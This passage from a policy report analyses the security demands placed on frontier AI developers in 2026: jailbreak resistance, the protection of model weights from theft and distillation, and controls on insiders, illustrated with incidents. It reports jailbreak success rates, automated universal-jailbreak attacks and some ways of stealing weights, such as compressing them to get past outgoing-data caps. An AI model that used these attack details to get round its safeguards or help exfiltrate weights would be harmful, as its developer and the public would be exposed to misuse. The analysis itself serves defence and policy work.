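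Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, and Stamos works for an AI security start-up. Moussouris had read it, though at Anthropic's invitation. She has said that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Anthropic also says that the government's testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the evidence so far, Amazon's finding was minor. The officials' fear of a worse jailbreak was more reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable before Amazon found anything.

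Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, in over 99% of cases by its own count, but she was right that defenders would get a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that Fable 5 now sent routine debugging to a less capable model and that most affected organisations would never qualify for Mythos.

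Anthropic later loosened its cyber safeguards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, but it still hands over requests to write exploits rather than answering them itself. Anthropic expects the safeguards to intervene about 60% less often for its coding users. Part of that expected reduction comes from permitting more requests rather than from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

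### How much work a universal jailbreak takes

It would take a universal jailbreak to justify the officials' fear. The UK's AI Security Institute has the best public evidence on how hard these are to find. In December 2025, it reported that, for certain kinds of harmful request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. But every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

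*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the staff who attack systems to test them), credits the improvement to companies' targeted spending on classifiers and extra training, not to smarter models. Protection is therefore strong where a company has chosen to spend and often poor elsewhere, so a claim that a model is hard to jailbreak means little unless it specifies the kind of request. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past its safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

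More recent results are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In February, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation like this could make hours of expert work a poor measure of how hard safeguards are to break, since software can keep trying without an expert.

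Fable 5 resisted attacks better than its predecessors. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's own automated tests, which used mostly simple tasks, an attacking system that could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Outside testers made about 100,000 attempts in the bug bounty and found two jailbreaks, each working only for a specific task. Soon after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most serious class on its draft severity scale.

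Safeguards that take an expert several hours to bypass will deter a bored teenager and perhaps an ordinary criminal, but a foreign intelligence service can spend thousands of hours on the task. Against such an attacker, the required effort helps mainly by giving the developer time to notice the attack, so the strength of the classifiers can't really be judged separately from the monitoring behind them.

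### The demand that no jailbreak be possible

One way out of the June dispute, according to a line from Axios that thezvi quotes, was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models. thezvi dismissed this as impossible. It is still worth setting out the argument for it, because the demand sounds like common sense:

1. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 could help someone do very serious harm.
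2. A jailbreak removes those safeguards.
3. If a jailbreak is possible, a malicious user will eventually find one and do serious harm before Anthropic can stop it.
4. A government should not allow the general release of a model that will give malicious users this kind of help.
5. Therefore, Anthropic should release Fable 5 to the public only if no jailbreak is possible.

Anthropic's own statements support the first premise. The company says that Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

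The second premise is false as stated. Minor and narrow jailbreaks leave most of the safeguards working, and only a universal jailbreak comes close to removing them. Changing "jailbreak" to "universal jailbreak" throughout the argument can fix this, but then Amazon's finding no longer counts against Fable 5.

The third premise claims that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak and that they will do serious harm before Anthropic reacts. The first claim is likely, and Anthropic expects it to come true. The second is much less certain. Anthropic is betting that a universal jailbreak will be so slow and expensive to develop that the company can catch the attacker first. This is a reasonable bet for hacking, because a large attack usually takes many requests. It is a worse bet for any harm that needs only a few good answers, because the attacker still has those answers after the account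 is shut.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. Accepting it means treating the potential harm as so bad that no benefit to other users could outweigh it. People who reject it will want to know how likely the harm is, what defenders would lose, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It said that applying the June standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. A system that refused every request would resist jailbreaks perfectly, so the difficulty is in building one that is also useful, especially for programming.

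But under this argument, Anthropic should release the model only if it can meet the standard, so it can always comply by not releasing it. A supporter of the demand will say that if developers cannot guard a dangerous model, that is a reason to keep it off the market.

This reply is stronger than it first looks, but it needs a limit. Every model on the market can probably be jailbroken somehow, including the ones that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, so an unrestricted rule would take them all off the market. A supporter can avoid this by applying the rule only to models that would be extremely dangerous without safeguards. Weaker models could then stay on sale, because jailbreaking them gives users less dangerous help. This position is consistent, and for models below the danger threshold, it answers Anthropic's complaint that the rule would halt the industry.

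The restricted rule is most persuasive for biology, where one success could be catastrophic and nobody can send out a patch. It is less persuasive for hacking, because defenders can use the same help to repair their software and attackers may soon have another source. When Stamos spoke to Hendrix, the Chinese company Z.ai had just released GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download, and Stamos put it only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Keeping Fable 5 off the market might therefore have delayed attackers by only months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used the stronger model to fix their software in the meantime, but the June order took Mythos 5 away from them as well.

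Adopting the restricted rule also changes what the government is asking for. If only perfect resistance is acceptable, and no developer can provide it, better classifiers will never satisfy the demand. The developer has to make a less capable model or keep this one from the public. An official who wants that should ask for it directly instead of asking the company to fix a jailbreak. Even if Anthropic withdrew the model, it would still have to protect the weights.

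## Weight security: keeping the model from being stolen

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft or copying. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model on rented computers, without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring, and could train away its refusals. Anthropic couldn't cut off the thief's access by suspending an account, because the thief wouldn't need one.

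Weight security does not prevent jailbreaks. Even if no intelligence service could reach a model's weights, a customer could still trick the model into writing ransomware. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, lists weight security and deployment safeguards as separate components.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The public cannot jailbreak Model 2 because they have no access to it, but someone could still steal its weights.

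### What makes weights worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the standard work on the subject. It argues for concentrating on weights partly because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

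Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model, by contrast, fill terabytes, and few people need read access to all of them.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* recounts, identified 38 distinct ways to attack. They estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels to match:

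| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

State agencies appear at both of the top levels, which differ largely in how much the agencies will spend on one target. A government that tells a developer to "secure the weights" without naming an attacker could mean any of the five levels.

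The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into something engineers can build. More than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), issued in March and updated in June, adds 43 controls to NIST's general catalogue of security measures. This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to arrange. The target date for level 5 is 2028 or 2029.

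A developer can train a new classifier in two weeks, as Anthropic did in June, but the developer can't reach level 5 security in that time, even if ordered to. An official who believes that a model needs level 5 protection today is in effect asking the developer not to have the model.

### The level that developers have reached

Anthropic has applied its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its strongest models since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026 it said the standard was meant to protect against most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-like resources and can build new attacks from zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker).

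People can easily confuse the two scales because both have a level 3. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 covers only unsophisticated ones. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3.

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, at or just below RAND's level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact placing, but it matters much less to whether the companies can keep state hackers out, because Anthropic conceded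 in its August risk report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can reliably do so. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Even the narrower promise to stop criminals could become harder to keep. ASL-3 assumes that very few non-state groups can build attacks from unknown flaws, but Mythos is good at finding such flaws. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). In a misuse report that month, Anthropic (2026) said that a largely automated method of attack, first seen in a suspected state campaign in 2025, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. If many groups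 can now do what about ten could do before, protection designed against less capable groups will stop fewer attackers.

### How developers protect the files

The simplest protection is to keep the weights in few places and separate those places from everything else. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but will probably move them into data centres. Anthropic divides its network into zones so that an attacker who breaks into a less sensitive system can't move directly into a more sensitive one. It also blocks software from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

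Complete isolation would put a developer out of business, because customers have to reach the model over the internet. But neither customers nor most employees need access to the weights. RAND recommends interfaces that let people use the model without being able to copy it. When employees do need access to the weights, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve it. Staff with special privileges have to log in again every hour on a device the company has authorised, and its systems reject sensitive commands from unapproved network locations even when the password is right. Some of these measures also restrain employees, as staff vetting does, so they are insider-risk controls too.

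A developer can encrypt stored weights, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and an administrator or intruder may then be able to read them. A secure enclave addresses this problem in hardware. It is a sealed-off part of a processor that lets an approved program use the weights while hiding them from the rest of the machine. SecurityWeek reported at the time that RAND wanted developers to adopt enclaves, among other measures, as standard.

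This matters more when another company owns the computers. Anthropic offers its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, argues that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the company hosting them. It adds that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies at those hosting companies and probably can't. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied with a note, which the writer found hard to interpret. Whoever is right, a demand that binds only the developer will not cover all the protection the weights need if the hosting company controls the machines.

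Anthropic's list of ten controls shows what kind of work weight security involves, but outsiders can't tell from it how well the controls work. In the August version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document.

### Limits on outgoing data

Unlike passwords, model weights are so large that a developer can slow their theft by capping how fast data leaves the computers that hold them.

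Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, which is a million megabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, copying them takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes nearly 12 days. The times for other sizes follow in the same way:

| Amount to copy | At 100 MB a second | At 10 MB a second | At 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
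| 4 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

The cap gives the security team time to notice the theft but doesn't stop it. If the team cuts the connection after one day at the slowest speed, the thief has about 86 gigabytes, less than 9% of the terabyte, and that won't run as a working model. If nobody notices, the thief has the whole terabyte in 12 days.

Ordinary business can continue under a low cap because text takes up little space. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte a second leaves room for more than 150 such answers every second. A large service needs more than that, but if the developer allows 1 megabyte a second on each of twenty routes, a thief with access to all of them could copy a terabyte in 14 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the total across all routes.

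A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Storing each number less precisely can cut a model to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, which would shorten a 12-day transfer to about three days. A network cap also does nothing to stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk. An official who wants this measure should therefore ask how long a complete theft would take by the fastest route and how soon the developer would notice it, rather than how fast any one connection is.

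### The April 2026 access to Mythos

In April 2026 a small group of people used Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, without Anthropic's permission. The Next Web reported that the group, who belonged to a private Discord channel, got in on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, apparently by guessing the model's web address. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that the guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

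Anthropic's August report describes what seems to be the same episode, though the details differ. It says a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological requests, but nobody took any weights. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

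*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this a breach of Anthropic's systems and discusses it alongside RAND's levels. It was certainly a security failure, but those levels rate the protection of weights, and no weights were taken. The failure was in Anthropic's misuse safeguards, which did not control who could use a less guarded version of the model, and in its control over contractors.

For two weeks these people had much of what a thief would have had, a very capable model with some of its safeguards missing. But Anthropic could end this by changing something on its own systems, and once it did, the group had only the answers it had already received. A thief with the weights could have kept using the model. A practical test for weight theft is therefore whether the developer can still stop the use from its own systems. Officials who suspect that a foreign group has "access" to a model, as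 some reportedly did in June, need to know whether the group has the weights or is using the model through the developer's systems before they can ask for a remedy.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation, or training a new model on an existing one's answers, is harder to classify because the copier can use ordinary accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

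Distillation has effects similar to those of theft. The developer can close the accounts but can't recall the new model, and Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But the original weights stay where they are, and the copy is only partial, since its quality also depends on the model the copier started with. Distillation is a borderline case under RAND's scope because it involves both "mimicry" of weights, which RAND included, and the misuse of legitimate access, which RAND left out.

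Outgoing-data limits, enclaves and two-person approval do not help against distillation. Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided that they make the copier's model measurably better at high-risk tasks. If each transcript ran to 10,000 words, the whole set would be about 600 megabytes, which could pass through a cap of 1 megabyte a second in ten minutes. The traffic would also look like ordinary answers, because it consists of them.

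Changing what users see does help. Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the attackers want a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic therefore shows users a summary of the reasoning. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase the remarks Fable makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these defences by fine-tuning models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic said the defences were not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

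Distillation therefore belongs with misuse safeguards, since developers use the same tools against it: account checks, monitoring and control over the model's output. A government that wants to stop distillation should still name it separately, because a developer could block every request for attack code and leave its model easy to distil.

Success against distillation may make weight security more urgent. Anthropic argues that as stricter customer checks and better defences against copying block the easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. This prediction about attackers' incentives is plausible, but no one has measured the effect. An official who orders stronger barriers against foreign users should consider whether the weights are secure enough to withstand more attempts to steal them.

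### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

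This was a real intrusion, but no weights were stolen. It does not show that an attacker could steal the weights in 12 hours, because dividing a network into zones is supposed to contain this sort of break-in. It also does not show that the zones work. Testing that would require starting from the business systems and trying to reach the weights.

The internal messages could matter for a different reason, which is that they may contain valuable knowledge about how to train models. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that nobody can isolate this knowledge in a single file. It is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation can pass some of it on. A foreign developer with enough computing power could use it to build a strong model without stealing any weights. If a government mainly fears that a rival country will catch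 up, protecting the weights deals with only part of the problem, and a limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect the training knowledge.

### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. No one can withdraw the weights after publication, either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published a model's weights in January 2025.

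Public models also affect how much the theft of a private one would matter. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, a thief who took Mythos 5 in June would have gained hacking abilities that anybody could download by mid-August. Even a couple of months' head start is valuable to an attacker with targets in mind, and Anthropic's finding covered only hacking, so the stolen model might still have had other dangerous advantages. But the case for spending heavily to protect a particular set of weights weakens as public models catch up, so it is strongest for a developer's newest model, including one it hasn't released.

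If a developer intends to publish its model's weights, a demand for lasting weight security is effectively a demand not to publish. An official who wants that should say so before the release. After the release, the only protection that might still hold is a limit on the model's capabilities, which the developer would have had to build in beforehand.

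## Insider-risk controls: guarding against people with authorised access

Insider-risk controls guard against people to whom the developer has given access, such as employees, contractors and the staff of a cloud company that hosts its models, whereas most weight security aims to keep strangers out. The attacker's authorised access defines this kind of demand, so it covers several harms that have little else in common. An intruder who uses an employee's stolen password is still an outsider, even if the access log shows the employee's name.

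### What an insider can do

The most obvious harm an insider can do is theft. In 2024 the Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding with moving Google's AI trade secrets from its network to a personal account while secretly tied to AI companies in China. Controls against insider theft overlap with weight security. A cap on outgoing data slows an employee as much as a hacker, and requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights also stops an intruder who has taken over a single account.

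Unlike theft, sabotage doesn't require anything to leave the company. An employee could mislabel some of a classifier's training examples so that it learns to let harmful requests through, or switch off monitoring for a friend's account. Defences against theft mostly look for data going out, so they would probably miss both.

An insider may also simply use an internal model without taking its weights. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that developers' internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. Even routine testing can expose staff to dangerous material, since someone who tests an unreleased model on chemical weapons reads its answers. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a less guarded model without taking any weights.

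An insider may act for a foreign government because of money, loyalty or threats to relatives. This is a cause of the other harms, but it needs separate attention because someone can pass every check when hired and come under pressure years later. The best-known case involved Twitter. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. AI developers hold comparable material in their users' conversations.

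An official who asks only for secure weights will therefore get some protection against theft by insiders, and very little against the rest.

### Access by role and two-person approval

The cheapest control is to give people only the access their jobs require. Two-person approval then stops anyone from taking the most dangerous actions alone. Anthropic already uses it for access to weights.

A small calculation shows why developers combine the two. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would steal the weights if they could. The figure is made up, but the pattern holds for any small number:

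| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

If a developer requires two people with access to agree before either can act, a thief has to find an accomplice instead of acting alone. Cutting the number of people with access from 100 to 20 helps even without this rule, but it helps more with it.

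The calculation's weak point is that it treats employees as independent of one another. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can try to recruit a second. A busy colleague who approves every request without reading it is almost as useful to a thief as an accomplice. Two-person approval therefore adds much protection only if the second person understands the request and has time to refuse it.

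Requiring a colleague's approval is also practical only for rare actions, such as copying weights or disabling a classifier. Engineers may use an internal model all day, and colleagues could not approve every prompt.

### Logging prompts and answers

For everyday use, the developer can keep logs instead. Companies with sensitive technology have traditionally logged who opened which file. Just Security argues that this is not enough for an AI developer, because an internal model can produce controlled information when asked, without anyone opening a file. The developer should also log what staff ask the model and what it answers. These logs deter misuse, help detect it, and give the company a record if it has to report a violation to the government.

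Logs of staff prompts and model answers do not prevent misuse by themselves, and they are hard to interpret. Staff who test models for weapons knowledge have to ask about weapons, so their logs look much like those of someone planning an attack. Reviewers therefore need to know each person's job as well as their prompts. A question about nerve agents is routine from a chemist on the testing team but alarming from an engineer who works on billing. The logs also contain dangerous answers, so they need protection too, and the people they cover should not be able to edit them.

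### The technology control plan

Other industries have had to manage this sort of access for decades. Defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities employ foreign nationals around technology that they are not allowed to share freely with those employees. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set who may use which technology and on what conditions.

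The Commerce Department's export bureau looks for six elements in such a plan. At an AI developer they might take forms like these:

| Element | What it could mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive answers for the plan and can refuse access to senior researchers |
| Physical security | Locks, badges and cameras for server rooms, test laboratories and meeting rooms |
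| Information security | Access by role, two-person approval, and logs of prompts and answers |
| Personnel screening | Checks on staff that depend on what they can reach |
| Training | Staff learn which answers from a model may count as controlled technology |
| Self-evaluation | The company tries to break its own rules, for example by requesting a copy of the weights without a good reason |

Most employees would notice little change, because they never need controlled information. The plan is meant to identify the few posts that require it, so that the company can restrict those posts or apply for a licence.

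Export controls fit AI models imperfectly because nobody can list everything a model might say, whereas an aircraft company can list its controlled drawings. An answer might fall under the Commerce Department's rules, the State Department's stricter rules for military technology, or neither, and the developer can't always tell beforehand. Under the military rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that developers may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, while still letting them use the model for other things.

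A plan written to satisfy export law concerns the release of technology to foreign persons, so a company could follow it closely and still do nothing about an American employee who wants to sabotage a classifier. A developer that wants protection against all insiders has to apply the same controls to everyone.

### Vetting in proportion to the post

Access controls limit what a bad employee can do, while vetting tries to keep such a person out of the post. The US government grades its positions by the damage that someone in them could cause, and investigates people accordingly. Just Security proposes that AI developers do the same.

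Most staff would need only an immigration status check and a search for their names on government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for hacking or weapons knowledge, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would get something closer to a security clearance. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire about matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble, and the checks would continue while they held the post. The SL5 Task Force's security standard proposes similar tiers.

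Scaling insider-risk controls to each person's authorised access concentrates the cost and intrusion where the danger is greatest. But authorised access is a poor guide to the danger posed by people who go beyond it.

Employment law also restricts vetting in California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that gets a background report from an outside investigator must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission, and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. If the candidate is an agent, the report would reveal what investigators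 know.

### The offer of help in NSPM-11

A possible way round this appeared a week before the Anthropic letter. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly covers military and intelligence agencies' use of AI, but one paragraph gives the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

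Just Security suggests that under such a partnership, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. It also proposes that Congress override the California procedures for a narrow set of sensitive positions and leave them in force for all others.

Both ideas would make vetting easier but would disadvantage the people vetted. Someone who can see a report can point out that it has confused them with another person of the same name. With only a recommendation, neither the employee nor the employer could find the mistake. A fair scheme would need a way to appeal, perhaps to an official who can see the file.

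The memorandum is also a modest commitment, since companies may decline and agencies may build a partnership that involves no vetting. The deadline fell on 3 October. The same sentence offers red-team exercises, better data-centre security and help with research, and the full paragraph also aims to stop distillation, so a company that accepts "help with security" under it would still have to ask which kind.

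### Nationality, or contacts and conduct

Administration officials had considered something much blunter. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that they floated barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The order to Anthropic ten days later did briefly bar the company's own foreign staff. The reasoning for a permanent rule would presumably run like this:

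1. Foreign governments want the secrets of American AI developers and will use insiders to get them.
2. An insider can do serious damage before anyone notices.
3. Nationality is the best available sign of who might work for a foreign government.
4. The damage prevented would outweigh the loss of the foreign staff's work.
5. Therefore, developers should keep foreign nationals away from frontier models.

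The Twitter case and the charges against Ding are strong evidence that governments and foreign companies benefit from insiders. Insiders could also do damage that goes unnoticed, though good logging and two-person approval make this less likely. Most of the disagreement is about whether nationality is a good enough sign of insider risk and what the downsides of acting on it would be.

The one real advantage of screening by nationality is that an employer can check it in minutes and an employee can't easily hide it. An employee's contacts are much harder to establish, because a review relies heavily on what people disclose and a trained agent will disclose nothing useful.

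Citizenship is a poor guide to whether a government has a hold over someone. A researcher who left a country to escape its government may still have its passport, while a citizen with large debts may be easy to recruit. *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Department of Justice, 2025) reports that two of the four people charged in a case about illegal AI chip exports were US citizens. They did not work for AI developers, so the case shows only that citizenship is no guarantee. Making a citizenship rule public adds to the problem, because a foreign intelligence service can then recruit people the rule doesn't cover.

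The alternative is to judge each person's contacts and conduct. American arms export rules already use a version of this test for certain transfers. Nationality alone does not bar someone, and the employer can look for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk.

This test is closer to a nationality rule than its supporters suggest. Almost anyone who grew up in China and phones their parents has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If reviewers treat that as disqualifying, they will exclude much the same people, only more slowly. The test is fairer only if a contact leads to questions rather than a refusal, and if reviewers ask American-born staff the same questions.

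The harm from excluding foreign staff is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by the research group MacroPolo that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a rule would exclude, since they include naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that so many foreigners work on these models that applying the June restrictions to every developer might make building them unprofitable or even illegal. *A Kill Switch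 for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises the more immediate concern that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

A supporter of exclusion can answer much of this by limiting the rule to a few countries and a few posts, such as those with access to raw weights, so that little talent is lost. That is a much better argument, and even Just Security accepts something like it for weapons-related tests. But these are also the posts where a developer can afford the most thorough vetting, so it has the least need to use nationality as a shortcut. For most other posts, the shortcut would lose too much talent. On balance, the case for judging individuals is stronger, provided that someone, probably the government, can find out about their contacts.

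### The OpenAI arrest as a test case

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI and a Saudi national. Prosecutors allege in the complaint that he hid a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room around 28 September (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI staff found it on 30 September. Executives used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government.

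Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The trial starts in January. The complaint does not allege spying, although officials presented the arrest as a defence against foreign threats. Judge Alex Tse said "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now" when he granted bail in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports. The motive is unknown, so for now the case is best treated as an alleged attempt to take secrets.

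Weight security was almost irrelevant to the incident. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Two-person approval would not have helped either, because a person can plant a recorder without anyone's approval.

Physical security was the most important control. OpenAI's rules did not allow Alfozan to use the room, but according to prosecutors they did not keep him out. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI then installed one, which filmed him checking behind the television the following week. A badge lock and regular searches for devices would have been the obvious precautions, and OpenAI did find this device within about two days.

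Logs would probably have been more useful for investigating him afterwards than for catching him beforehand. According to the complaint, he used a productivity tool to look up building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, which many employees do for ordinary reasons. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder, which an employer's staff logs would not normally include.

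Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, report prosecutors' claim that the former worker was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture. Vetting that reviews foreign contacts is meant to identify such relationships. But he worked on the product team, and under a graded vetting scheme he might have had only the lightest checks, unless his job also involved unreleased models. A reviewer who learned of the contact could reasonably have seen it as a job offer, which is not unusual for an AI engineer. The sensible response would have been to ask him about it and keep checking, which might or might not have prevented anything.

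A nationality rule would have done less than the headlines about a "Saudi national" suggest. The man's lawyers say that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a lawful permanent resident since 2020, and had a citizenship interview due in November. As Rozenshtein explains, an export control on model weights would reach only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so it would not have applied to him. A rule restricting access to citizens would have excluded him in September, but perhaps not a few months later, when he might have become a citizen. Even a ban on his using frontier models would not have kept him out of a conference room. To do that, OpenAI would have had to stop employing non-citizens or control who could enter the room.

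## Testing the list against the US orders of June and October 2026

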